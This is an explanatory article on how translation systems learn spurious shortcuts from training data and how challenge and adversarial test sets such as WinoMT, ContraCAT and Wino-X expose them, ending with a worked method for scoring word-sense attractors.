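# Dataset artifacts and shortcut learning in neural machine translation, and the adversarial test sets that expose them

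## How training data can teach a translation system the wrong rule

Neural machine translation is automatic translation by a neural network that has learned from examples of human translation. Most patterns in those examples are sound guides to meaning, but some merely happen to hold in the training text. A network that depends on one of these will translate ordinary sentences well but mistranslate sentences that break the pattern, with no sign of error. Researchers build special test sentences to find such failures.

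In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) gave Google Translate the sentence "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". The year shows that "spring" is the season, which in German is *Frühling*. Google Translate instead used *Quelle*, a source of water, and produced *John traf seine Frau in der heißen Quelle von 1988*. Without the word "hot", it translated "spring" correctly as the season.

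Their explanation is that "hot spring" is paired with *Quelle* much more often than with *Frühling* in the training text. For Google's system, this was a guess, because they did not have its training text. In a public collection of film subtitles, they found that "hot" was one of the words that appeared most often with "spring" in the water sense, while "summer" and "winter" appeared with the season. The example remains useful because the error involves only one word, although the mistranslation no longer occurs. Google announced in December 2025 that Translate had begun using its Gemini language model to interpret context, for English and nearly 20 other languages, including German.

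### What the system learns from

A conventional neural translation system trains on parallel text, which means sentences paired with their human translations, usually millions of them. For each pair the network reads the English sentence as a sequence of words or word fragments (tokens). It then predicts the German sentence one token at a time, giving every token in its German vocabulary a probability. The penalty, or loss, at each step is

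−log p(correct next German token | English sentence, German tokens so far).

The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct token a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The training procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of pairs.

The network is trained without any explicit information about meaning, including the fact that "spring" is a homograph, a written word with several unrelated meanings. Some training pairs have *Frühling* on the German side and others have *Quelle*. Any feature of the English sentence that makes the right one more probable will lower the loss, such as a nearby "hot" or a year after "of".

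A large language model that translates when prompted learned to do so by predicting the next token in general text, most of it in one language at a time. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes translation as one of many abilities that come out of that general objective. Sentence pairs still matter a good deal. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish web text, then repeated the training without any document that mixed two languages. Such documents made up about 2% of the text. Without them, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contained real translations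 (thesis abstracts, dictionaries, Airbnb listings) raised it to 20.2, though these were only about 14% of the mixed-language text, or roughly 0.3% of all the training text. Timing also matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), models given all their parallel text at the start of training had lost the ability to translate by later checkpoints.

Today's commercial models are far larger than these, so the proportions may not carry over. But the difference in training data still matters to anyone testing them. A conventional system learns to translate "hot spring" from sentence pairs that someone could, in principle, count, while a language model learns it from a few scattered translations and an enormous amount of English text about bathing.

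### Artifacts, shortcuts and the tests for them

A *dataset artifact* is a regularity in the training data that helps to predict the training translations but is not a reliable guide to meaning. The link between "hot" and *Quelle* is one. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a system has learned from an artifact, such as "if 'hot' stands before 'spring', write *Quelle*". It gives right answers on typical inputs and wrong ones where the regularity breaks. Finding an artifact in the data does not prove that a system has learned a shortcut, since a system may train on text full of artifacts and still learn better rules.

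A *challenge set* is a test set chosen or written to probe one known difficulty rather than to represent typical text. An example is two hundred sentences that use "spring" in its various meanings. An *adversarial test set* is a challenge set whose sentences the tester selected or altered because a system is likely to fail on them, such as sentences about the season with "hot" inserted. The word "adversarial" comes from security research, but there doesn't have to be an attacker.

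### Why training settles on the simple rule

Suppose the data support two rules, a crude one that is nearly always right and a subtler one that is always right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why training may not find the subtler rule. The usual loss function provides little pressure to learn more once a simple predictor works, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch updating described above, tends to find simple functions anyway.

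LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a case simple enough to follow throughout training. Each example is a string of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers alone carries any information about the label, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and its opposite in the rest. All the other numbers are noise. The network has two layers and gets fresh examples at every step.

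The third number predicts the label by itself, so every batch pushes its weight in a useful direction from the beginning. The weights on the first two numbers help only once they have lined up with each other, and their early push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. Both kinds of weight grow by a similar proportion per step, but the shortcut starts ahead. Soon the network classifies almost every training example correctly by a comfortable margin. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, so the weight updates shrink, and the XOR feature, which would have had to be learned from the same examples, hardly grows.

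The theorem covers about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR if no shortcut existed. By the end of those steps, as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions. Guessing would do much better on the exceptions, where the network is reliably wrong, as Google Translate was in the "hot" example.

The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so that exceptions almost vanish from the data. When LaBonte and Muthukumar held λ at a large enough constant in simulations with *d* = 100, the network learned XOR later in training, but it also kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. A two-layer classifier with two possible answers is also very different from a translation system. The example matches XOR only loosely, because "spring of 1988" is itself a fairly simple pattern. It resembles XOR in how the words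 interact, since "hot" points to water *unless* something like a year follows.

A study of real languages found the same order, with the easy rule learned first. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and tested it on single-word translation at 200 checkpoints. Early on, the model mostly copied the word it was given. Copying sometimes gives the right answer, since Spanish *incorrectamente* is also correct Portuguese, but at its peak it accounted for 56.3% of all outputs. The model first translated words that shared no tokens with their translations after about 11 billion tokens of training. Some outputs mixed copying with translation. For example, when asked to translate German *irrtümlich* (mistaken) into French, the model copied the opening "irr" and continued to *irréparable*. The model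 did eventually learn to translate some words without copying, but its final accuracy was 32.1%.

### Where the idea came from

Geirhos and colleagues popularised the word "shortcut" in this sense, using it to describe cases from several fields. Image classifiers recognised cows by the grass under them and failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from hospitals in its training data because it had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

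The clearest precedent in language is natural language inference, in which a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, the best-known dataset, and their writing habits left clues to the correct label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a plain text classifier could correctly label much of the test data without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues ran such a "hypothesis-only" baseline on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) and urged that every new dataset come with one.

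The effect is easy to reproduce. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small model on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 61.6% of the labels right, where always giving the same answer would get 33.3%. With both sentences, the model reached 89.4%. The phrase "nobody is" occurs with the contradiction label 1,784 times in the training data and never with any other. Román Jaimes infers that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on such correlations. That inference goes slightly beyond the evidence. The 61.6% score shows that the artifact exists and how accurate a model can be when it has nothing else to use, but only a test of the 89.4% model can show whether that model also relies on the artifact. Having language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers does not remove the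 problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of giveaway in hypotheses that language models wrote.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Developers normally hold back part of their data from training and use it for testing. This catches memorisation but not shortcuts, because a random split puts the artifact in both sets. If "hot" stands before "spring" in a thousand sentence pairs and the German has *Quelle* in 980 of them (invented numbers), the held-out pairs will show about the same ratio, and a system that always chooses *Quelle* after "hot" will score about 98% on them. Using the whole sentence to choose the meaning would add only two points, too small a difference to notice in an average over a whole test set.

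*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an example from another task, detecting fake news in Urdu. In one collection, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A model trained on 80% of this collection scored an F1 of 0.929 (1 is perfect) on the other 20%. Haroon then applied a model trained on the same collection to a second one, where both real and fake articles were about 165 words long, and it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake. The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.005 on the second collection, but that figure must be for the "real" class alone, since labelling everything fake on a balanced set gives a macro F1 of about a third.

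More data from the same source would not have helped. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple model of biased collection. The source is balanced between two labels, but whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the collector discards the example with probability *r* and draws another. The favoured label then appears on 1/(2 − *r*) of the examples containing that word. For *r* = 0.5 that is two thirds, whatever the size of the dataset. A larger sample only makes the artifact easier for both a statistician and the network to detect.

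### When is relying on a collocation a mistake?

Words that occur together are evidence about meaning, so one could object that a translation system is not at fault for relying on them. A human translator who reads "hot spring" also thinks of water first, and is usually right.

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a true language-understanding problem, no single word should carry any information about the answer. Every simple correlation between a word and a label is therefore spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a good film review. In translation, this standard would make nearly everything a system knows about word choice spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy grammar in which single words carry no information only if the probabilities are perfectly balanced, which they almost never will be in real text. If nearly every word correlates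 with the label, the existence of a correlation cannot show whether a system is wrong to rely on it. Someone who knows the task has to say which changes to a sentence should leave the answer unchanged.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes necessary features from sufficient ones, a distinction that is needed for translation. A feature is *necessary* to the extent that replacing it would change the correct answer, and *sufficient* to the extent that adding it to an example would produce that answer by itself. The director's name in a film review is neither. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, and a good model has to use it. Joshi, Pan and He treat relying on such a feature as an error when the model ignores the other necessary features.

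Like "not", the word "hot" before "spring" is enough to go on in some sentences but not in others. In "We loved the hot spring", it is the only clue to whether "spring" means the water or the season, and replacing it with "long" changes the likely meaning. Translating "spring" as *Quelle* there is reasonable, even if the speaker meant the season. In "the hot spring of 1988", the year already shows that "spring" means the season, and "hot" only describes the weather. The 2020 system still changed its translation when "hot" was added, so it treated the word as sufficient evidence when it wasn't. It had translated the sentence correctly without "hot", so the error wasn't caused by a failure to learn the season sense.

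So the complaint is right about co-occurrence in general but wrong in this case. A fair test needs sentences in which the rest of the context fixes the sense and the collocation suggests a different one. Comparing two versions that differ by one word also avoids a problem that Joshi and colleagues point out. Testing a necessary feature often requires rewriting the context around it, and the new context brings new difficulties. They tested one model on two inference sets, both made of sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence doesn't entail the second. The model scored 93.6% on pairs from its usual kind of text and 56.2% on a purpose-built challenge set with rarer grammar, a gap that the shortcut can only partly explain.

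### What the tester can see

How anyone goes about building such sentences depends on what they can get at.

| What the tester has | What it allows while building sentences |
|---|---|
| Gradients (the system's weights and the direction in which each input change moves the loss) | A direct search for the edit that does most damage |
| Output scores (the probability of each candidate word) | Keeping edits that shift probability towards the wrong sense, even before the translation flips |
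| Outputs only (the finished translations) | Trial and error: translate many candidates and keep the failures |
| Training data only | Counting which words accompany which sense, then writing sentences that break the pattern |
| Neither the system nor its data | Working from knowledge of the two languages, or from counts in some other public text |

Emelin and colleagues note that earlier attacks on translation systems needed the system's gradients or output scores. Their attack needs only the training data, from which they calculate how strongly a context favours each sense of a word. A test set built this way is *model-agnostic*, meaning that its builder chose the sentences without using the tested system's weights, gradients, scores or outputs, so the set is not tailored to the failures of one system. The outputs are needed only afterwards, to see whether the system fails on those sentences.

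Counting occurrences in the training data is easy and exact for research systems trained on public parallel text, but much harder for language models. Körner and colleagues trained their own models because, they complain, even multilingual models released with intermediate checkpoints come with limited information about their training data. Someone testing a commercial model in 2026 can usually get its translations and little else. To build a model-agnostic test set, they have to count occurrences in another corpus and assume the model was trained on similar text.

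## Choosing which regularity to test

Testing for shortcuts starts with choosing one particular pattern, such as the link between "hot" and *Quelle*, because people can only write test sentences to break a pattern they have in mind. Researchers have documented misleading patterns in how translation systems handle gender, pronouns, idioms, repeated sentences and sentence length. Some counted the pattern in the training text or controlled it themselves, while others saw only the errors and inferred a likely cause.

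### Occupation and gender

The English word "doctor" doesn't show whether the person is a man or a woman, but Spanish, German and many other languages mark gender on the noun. A system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose between *el doctor* and *la doctora*. If most doctors in its training text are men, the masculine will usually be right. But it is wrong in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" refers to the doctor.

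In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) built WinoMT from 3,888 English sentences of this kind, taken from two existing datasets. It has almost equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of people in stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles. They used it to test four commercial systems and two academic ones, covering eight target languages. A word-alignment program found the word that translated "doctor", and a grammar analyser identified its gender, so the method needs no reference translations. Native speakers who checked samples of the output agreed with the automatic gender labels 87% of the time, and with each other 90% of the time.

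Stanovsky and colleagues found that Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1% of the Spanish sentences and 37.7% of the Russian ones. The best result for any system and language was Microsoft's 74.1% in German. A system could make these errors by defaulting to the masculine for everyone, or by following occupational stereotypes, so that doctors become men and nurses women. The study measured the two tendencies separately, as gaps in F1 score. Microsoft's German output had no gap between men and women, but a gap of 30.2 points between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles. The Arabic output of SYSTRAN, another commercial system, had a gap of 49.4 points between men and women and only 5.3 between kinds of role. Because "gender bias" covers both tendencies, the tester has to specify which one the sentences are meant to detect.

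One experiment with WinoMT suggests that the systems made little use of the pronoun. Google Translate rendered "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" with a male baker, *el panadero*, followed by *ella*, "she". When "the baker" was changed to "the pretty baker", it wrote the feminine *la panadera bonita*. Describing the women as "pretty" and the men as "handsome" throughout WinoMT raised accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%, although the pronouns already made the gender clear to a human reader.

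Stanovsky and colleagues took their stereotypes from US labour statistics and did not examine any system's training text. They therefore did not test the plausible inference that the systems learned the habit of stereotyping from lopsided data.

Later researchers have extended and reused WinoMT. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) added Czech and Polish. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) tested three openly available models, partly on two subsets of 1,584 sentences in which the same occupations appear with opposite pronouns. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) uses German source sentences, where the noun usually shows the person's gender. Most of the models still showed the bias, even though they could get the gender from the noun without working out what a pronoun refers to.

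*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested language models and Google Translate on translation into English from six languages with genderless pronouns, including Finnish, Turkish and Indonesian. In 1,567 of its 3,950 items, the context determines which English pronoun is correct. For example, the Indonesian for "Isabella loves sports and Ali loves music" is followed by a clause about wanting to be a professional athlete, so the English pronoun should be "she". A 2023 version of GPT-4 got 89.3% of these 1,567 items right, and Google Translate got 55.5%.

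Their overall scores were only 36.0% and 22.2%, but those figures depend on an odd answer key. In the other items, nothing settles the gender, and the only accepted pronoun is "one". For example, an item that introduces a Muslim king and a Christian queen has to continue with "One is helpful and kind". The totals imply that GPT-4 used "one" in about 1% of these items, and few English speakers would use it more often. Such items still show which gender a system favors when it has to guess. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

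### The nurses with the men's record

Much newer systems still make errors of this kind. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected hard sentences from volunteers for their Last Translation Benchmark, including "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". In Czech, Google Translate translated "nurses" as *sestry*, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote *zdravotní sestry*. *Sestra* is a feminine noun that also means "sister", so in all three translations two women hold a men's record. The human translator got the gender right with *dva noví zdravotníci*, "two new health workers", although this is less specific about the job.

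The likely artifact is that "nurse" is nearly always paired with *sestra* in English–Czech text. To check this, a tester could count how often "nurse" is paired with *sestra* and how often with a masculine word in a public collection of sentence pairs. Zouhar and colleagues give no such count, so the explanation is only a good guess.

The sentence does determine the correct translation, though the reader has to infer from the men's record that the nurses are men. Adding a second version, "The two new nurses share the 100m women's world record", would make the test more informative. It differs by one word and should give *sestry*. A system that writes *sestry* in both cases has not used the word "men's" to choose the gender. If the same system translates "The two new nurses are men" correctly, it can produce a masculine form, so the difficulty lies in the inference. The error is easy to spot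 because Czech also marks gender on the numeral and the adjective (*dvě nové* for women, *dva noví* for men).

None of this shows how often current systems get gender wrong, because the example comes from a benchmark that accepted only sentences on which nearly all the tested systems had failed.

### Pronouns

German translates "it" as *er*, *sie* or *es*, depending on the grammatical gender of the noun that "it" stands for. In "The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry", "it" refers to the cat, *die Katze*, so the translation must be *sie*. A system that cannot work out the reference can still be right fairly often by writing *es*, or by favouring the noun in a certain position.

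Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020), in *ContraCAT*, tested a system they had trained on film subtitles, with the preceding sentence included as context. They gave it three ready-made German translations, one for each pronoun, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability, which requires access to the system's output scores. On an existing set of 12,000 examples, the correct translation scored highest 75.4% of the time. They then changed the context in ways that should make no difference. Adding "it is true:" before the preceding sentence lowered accuracy to about 64%. In the 3,838 examples where they could add an owner to the noun, such as changing "the voice" to "Maria's voice", accuracy fell from 72.9% to 58%.

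These drops show that the system is fragile, but not what it relies on. To find out, Stojanovski and colleagues wrote simple templates. In sentences like "The cat and the actress were happy. However it was happier", "it" can only be the cat, yet the system chose *es* every time, whatever the gender of the animal. Other templates repeated a verb, as in "The cat ate and the dog drank", followed by "It ate a lot" or "It drank a lot". The system was right in 64.1% of cases when the repeated verb came from the first clause and in 39.0% when it came from the second, so position counted for more than meaning. It got the gender of individual nouns right 94% of the time. It was also perfect on sentences like "It was raining", where the answer is always *es*, so a test made only of those would have revealed no problem. Stojanovski and colleagues inferred the preferences for *es* and for a position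 from the system's choices.

In *Wino-X*, Emelin and Sennrich (2021) also counted pronouns in the training text. Their test sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". "It" refers to the trophy (German *sie*) in the first sentence and the suitcase (*er*) in the second. Each pronoun is right exactly once per pair, so a system that always prefers the same pronoun scores 50%. Nine models, three each for German, French and Russian, scored between 49.6% and 51.1%, while human raters averaged 84% to 88%, depending on the language.

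Emelin and Sennrich compared the pronouns that one model per language preferred with those in its training data. The German model preferred the neuter pronoun in about 48% of cases, although the neuter was correct in only 31%. In the training data, "it" was translated as neuter 4.5 times as often as feminine and 12 times as often as masculine.

The Russian case is more surprising. That model preferred the masculine pronoun in 79% of cases, but the masculine was right in 40%. The training data translated "it" as masculine 236,422 times and as feminine 225,560 times, which is nearly even. The preference did match the total frequency of the pronouns, whatever they translated, since the masculine one occurred about twice as often as the feminine. A tester who had counted only translations of "it" would have found no artifact. Three language pairs are not many, and Emelin and Sennrich could not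 count the German feminine in the same way because *sie* has several other uses, but the result is a reason to count total pronoun frequency as well.

They also trained some of the models a little further on balanced sentences. This cut the gender preference by more than 70% in German and Russian, but improved accuracy by 3.2% at most. These models seem to default to the preferred gender when they fail to identify what "it" refers to. In the "hot spring" case, by contrast, adding "hot" caused Google's system to replace a correct translation with a wrong one.

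### Idioms

Translating a phrase piece by piece usually works, and the words "kick" and "bucket" appear in training data far more often separately than in "kick the bucket". Piece-by-piece translation fails when the phrase means "die", but always translating it as "die" would also fail, on sentences such as "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over".

*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) tested translations of about 37,000 English sentences, containing 1,482 idioms, into seven European languages. A program labelled a translation "word for word" if it contained a literal translation of at least one of the idiom's keywords, and "paraphrase" otherwise. Depending on the language, it labelled 76% to 82% of figurative uses "word for word", compared with 91% to 95% of literal uses, so the translation systems distinguished the two to some extent.

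The 76% to 82% is not an error rate. Some idioms exist in both languages, so a German translator would render "play with fire" as *mit dem Feuer spielen*, which the program would label word for word. A paraphrase can also be wrong. The native or near-native speakers who checked samples judged only whether the keyword had a literal translation. For figurative sentences labelled word for word, they agreed with the program in 74% of cases for Danish and 97% for Italian.

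Dankers and colleagues also examined attention, the weights with which the network combines information from different words. When a system paraphrased an idiom, attention was stronger among the idiom's words, and weaker between them and the rest of the sentence, than it was for a literal phrase. This fits the idea that the network has to treat the idiom as a unit to avoid translating it piece by piece. The finding doesn't connect the failures to how often each idiom occurred in training, so the shortcut is again inferred from behaviour.

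### Sentences learned by heart

A system can also memorise a whole training sentence together with its translation, including any mistakes in the translation. In *Finding Memo*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) searched for such sentences in an English–German system trained on 48.2 million sentence pairs. They counted a training sentence as memorised if the system produced its exact, complete translation after reading no more than the first three quarters of the English.

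One training example paired "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with *Warum in Peru studieren?*, which leaves out the courses. The system gave the same German when the ending changed to "University Courses", "Short Courses" or "Summer Courses". But when the first word changed to "You", it translated the whole line as *Sie studieren in Peru? Spanischkurse*.

Raunak and Menezes found that memorisation was rare, with 520 cases among the 208,242 training sentences they checked. It was more common for repeated sentences, rising from 0.17% of those that occurred once in training to 0.32% of those that occurred twice. The rate for five occurrences was 0.72%, but this is based on only seven memorised sentences. For memorised sentences that had occurred only once, replacing a word towards the end left the German unchanged in 43.2% of trials, compared with 12.3% when the first word was replaced. Raunak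 and Menezes suspect that the opening words trigger the memorised translation. Adding an exclamation mark to the start of the sentence changed the translation in 339 of the 520 cases, and an automatic quality estimate rated the new translations much higher. This suggests that in most cases the system could translate the sentence but had reproduced the memorised translation instead.

This pattern is less well suited to a model-agnostic test because finding the memorised sentences requires running a system, but that system need not be the one under test. Google's and Microsoft's public translators also produced wrong, memorised translations for some sentences from this search. Raunak and Menezes give examples but don't report how often this happened.

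### Sentence length

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, grouped English–Czech sentence pairs by the number of Czech tokens, in ranges of ten, and trained a separate model on each group. Each model did best on test sentences of roughly the length it had trained on and worse on shorter or longer ones. The model trained on translations of 71 to 80 tokens produced output up to ten times too long when the correct translation had ten tokens or fewer.

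The failure is clearer in a simpler task. A network trained to copy strings of zeros and ones that were 11 to 15 characters long copied new strings of that length perfectly. It correctly copied 62.6% of shorter strings and none of the strings with 16 to 20 characters.

The causal evidence is stronger here than in any of the other studies because Variš and Bojar controlled each model's training data. They also joined two or three shorter pairs into artificial examples of 51 to 60 tokens, and models trained on these did about as well on long sentences as one trained on genuine long sentences. This suggests that the cause is length itself rather than the more complicated grammar of long sentences. An ordinary system trains on all lengths together, though, so its errors should be much milder. The full data were still very uneven, with 30.9 million pairs in the shortest range and 0.4 million in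 the 71-to-80-token range. Having so few examples probably hurt the long-sentence models as well.

### Why typing errors belong in a different test

Misspelled words also make translation systems fail, but they belong in a separate test set because they don't test a learned shortcut. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that even small amounts of such noise caused large drops in quality. Nothing in the training data ties "sprnig" to a particular wrong translation; the system fails because it has seen too little like it. In "the hot spring of 1988", every word is familiar, and the system is misled by the familiar combination "hot spring".

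Systems can therefore improve on typing errors without improving on shortcuts. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words and estimated how much quality a system would lose if every word had such an error. They measured quality with COMET, a learned metric, and all the systems scored between 84 and 89 on clean English–German text. A small model trained only on that language pair would lose about 74 points, Tower, a language model adapted for translation, about 19, and GPT-3.5 about 4. Size alone does not explain the difference, since two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters had very different losses. Despite these large gains, much newer models than GPT-3.5 fail on the sentence about the nurses, which contains no typing errors.

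The regularities discussed so far arose by accident, but someone who can get text into the training data can also plant one on purpose, which is called data poisoning. A planted pattern may combine words that rarely appear together in ordinary text, so a tester who starts from common words is unlikely to find it.

### What makes a regularity worth testing

A tester should be able to count how often the regularity occurs in the training data or in similar text. The test sentence has to make clear which translation is correct, and the error must be recognisable in the output, preferably by a program.

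| Regularity | Link to the training data | What settles the right answer | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender (Stanovsky and colleagues) | Inferred from behaviour | A pronoun elsewhere in the sentence | Wrong gender on the noun |
| Preference for *es* or for a position (Stojanovski and colleagues) | Inferred from behaviour | The preceding sentence | Higher probability for the wrong pronoun |
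| Frequent pronouns (Emelin and Sennrich) | Counted | One word, such as "large" | Higher probability for the wrong pronoun |
| Idioms, word for word (Dankers and colleagues) | Inferred from behaviour | The context of the idiom | A literal keyword, which is sometimes correct |
| Memorised sentences (Raunak and Menezes) | Counted, as repetitions | The words that changed | The same output after the change |
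| Sentence length (Variš and Bojar) | Controlled in training | The whole sentence | Output far too long or too short |

An inferred shortcut can still be worth testing, because the errors are real whatever caused them. But without counts from the training data, the tester can't predict that one noun should cause more trouble than another and then check whether it does. A bad score could also have several causes, as Microsoft's German and SYSTRAN's Arabic results showed for gender.

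The other two criteria exclude more sentences than one might expect. Some, such as the one about the king and the queen, have no right answer that an English speaker would naturally write. In others, the output doesn't show gender, because Spanish *sastre* (tailor) has no feminine form and the French article *l'* is the same for men and women.

Word sense does well on all three, so it is a good example to follow through every step of a test. Systems still make these errors. In 2026, most of the systems that Zouhar and colleagues tried translated "paper", in a sentence about submitting one to a scientific workshop, as *Papier*, the material, instead of *Artikel* or *Paper*. A program can count how often each meaning of a homograph occurs in a large set of sentence pairs, and which words, called attractors, accompany it. A test sentence can make the meaning clear by mentioning a year or a workshop.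 The translation can then be checked for the right word, which for "spring" is *Frühling* or *Frühjahr* if it means the season and *Quelle* if it means a water source. Because one meaning can have several correct translations, a tester needs a list of them all before counting anything.

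## Measuring which translation the training data favour

Emelin and colleagues made lists of this kind for 101 English nouns, such as "anchor" and "watch". They then counted how often words appeared with each meaning in the training data, and used the counts to score any sentence containing one of the nouns. The score shows whether the words around the homograph favour the right translation or a wrong one.

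### Sorting sentence pairs by meaning

They took candidates from two online lists of homographs and kept the nouns that have a different German noun for each meaning. The restriction to nouns matters because a system could distinguish "the spring" from "to spring" by grammar alone. The German nouns must differ for an error to be visible. Their list doesn't strictly follow the definition of a homograph as a word with unrelated meanings. It includes "letter", although the letter in an envelope and the letter of the alphabet have a common origin. This isn't a problem here, because German uses *Brief* for the first and *Buchstabe* for the second.

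For the translations they turned to BabelNet, a huge multilingual dictionary compiled automatically from sources such as Wikipedia. Each BabelNet entry groups words from many languages that share a meaning, but the entries are narrow, so several of them may cover what most people would call one meaning. Emelin and colleagues merged entries that had at least three German translations in common or shared a definition. The result is a *sense cluster*, the group of German words that translate one meaning of the homograph. They then corrected and extended the clusters by hand. The clusters for "spring" include:

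- season: *Frühling*, *Frühjahr*, *Lenz*
- water source: *Quelle*, *Quell*, *Wasserquelle*, *Brunnen*
- device: *Feder*, and compounds such as *Spiralfeder*

Manual correction is hard to avoid. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2019), in *The MUCOW test suite at WMT 2019*, built clusters from BabelNet without it so that they could cover many languages. A human annotator checked 50 random German words that their basic method had split into two or more senses, and found more than one sense in only 18. Merging entries with similar meanings raised precision from 33% to 67% but lowered recall from 48% to 28%. Some odd translations also remained, such as *Nachttopf* (chamber pot), which is listed as a correct answer for "Drain the pasta and return the pasta to the pot".

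Emelin and colleagues then used the clusters to sort the training data. The data consisted of 15 million pairs of film subtitles, averaging seven English words, and 4.9 million pairs from the European Parliament, news commentary and the web, averaging 21 words. They call the second collection the news domain. One program reduced every word to its dictionary form, so that "springs" counted as "spring". A word aligner found the German word that corresponded to the homograph. If that word was *Frühjahr*, the pair went into the season group.

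The human translation therefore labels the meaning, so nobody has to annotate it by hand. This fails when a German word belongs to two clusters. For example, *Fall* can translate "case" in the sense of a situation or a lawsuit. Emelin and colleagues left such pairs out.

### From counts to a score

They then counted the other English words in each group. Any word that occurs with the homograph is an attractor for the sense in that pair, so "hot" is an attractor for both the water source and the season, though it is stronger for one than the other. For the device, the most frequent attractors in the subtitles were "like", "back" and "thing", which could accompany almost anything. None of the published examples is a word like "the" or "of", so Emelin and colleagues probably filtered those out, although they don't mention it in the paper.

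The strength of a word's association with a sense is its *disambiguation bias*. The simpler of their two measures is the co-occurrence frequency of a word *w* and a sense *s*:

FREQ(w, s) = number of times w occurs with the homograph in sense s

The other is positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often the word and the sense occur together with how often they would by chance:

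PPMI(w, s) = max( P(w, s) / (P(w) × P(s)), 0 )

The probabilities are relative frequencies in the training pairs. A ratio of 2 means that the word occurs with the sense twice as often as it would by chance. The usual definition takes the logarithm of this ratio, which is negative for words that occur with the sense less often than they would by chance, and "max" replaces negative values with 0. Emelin and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm. In that form, "max" has no effect because the ratio can't be negative.

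The bias of a whole sentence *S* towards a sense is the average over its words, where |S| is the number of words and a word that never occurred with the sense counts as 0:

DB(S, s) = (1 / |S|) × sum of DB(w, s) over all words w in S

Here DB stands for either measure. The last step subtracts the bias towards the right sense from the bias towards the strongest wrong one:

DIFF(S) = DB(S, strongest wrong sense) − DB(S, right sense)

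A positive difference means the words of the sentence, taken together, are more strongly associated with a wrong sense than with the right one.

### The "hot spring" sentence as an example

The invented counts below show how the frequency difference works for "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". They exclude "John" and the function words, and the device sense is assumed to score lower than the water-source sense.

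| Word | With the season | With the water source |
|---|---|---|
| meet | 30 | 10 |
| wife | 10 | 6 |
| hot | 20 | 180 |
| 1988 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average with "hot"** | 25 | 49 |
| **Average without "hot"** | 26.7 | 5.3 |

With "hot", the difference is 49 − 25 = +24, so the counts favour the wrong translation. Without it, the difference is 5.3 − 26.7, or about −21, so the counts favour the right one. In 2020, Google Translate also gave the wrong translation with "hot" and the right one without it.

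In the table, "1988" favours the season by 40 to 0, but "hot" outweighs it because "hot" is much more common. The score also ignores word order. "Hot" would count just as much in "It was hot when John met his wife in the spring of 1988", where it is much less likely to mislead anyone. In real data a particular year would be rarer than in this table, so a tester might do better to count all years as one word.

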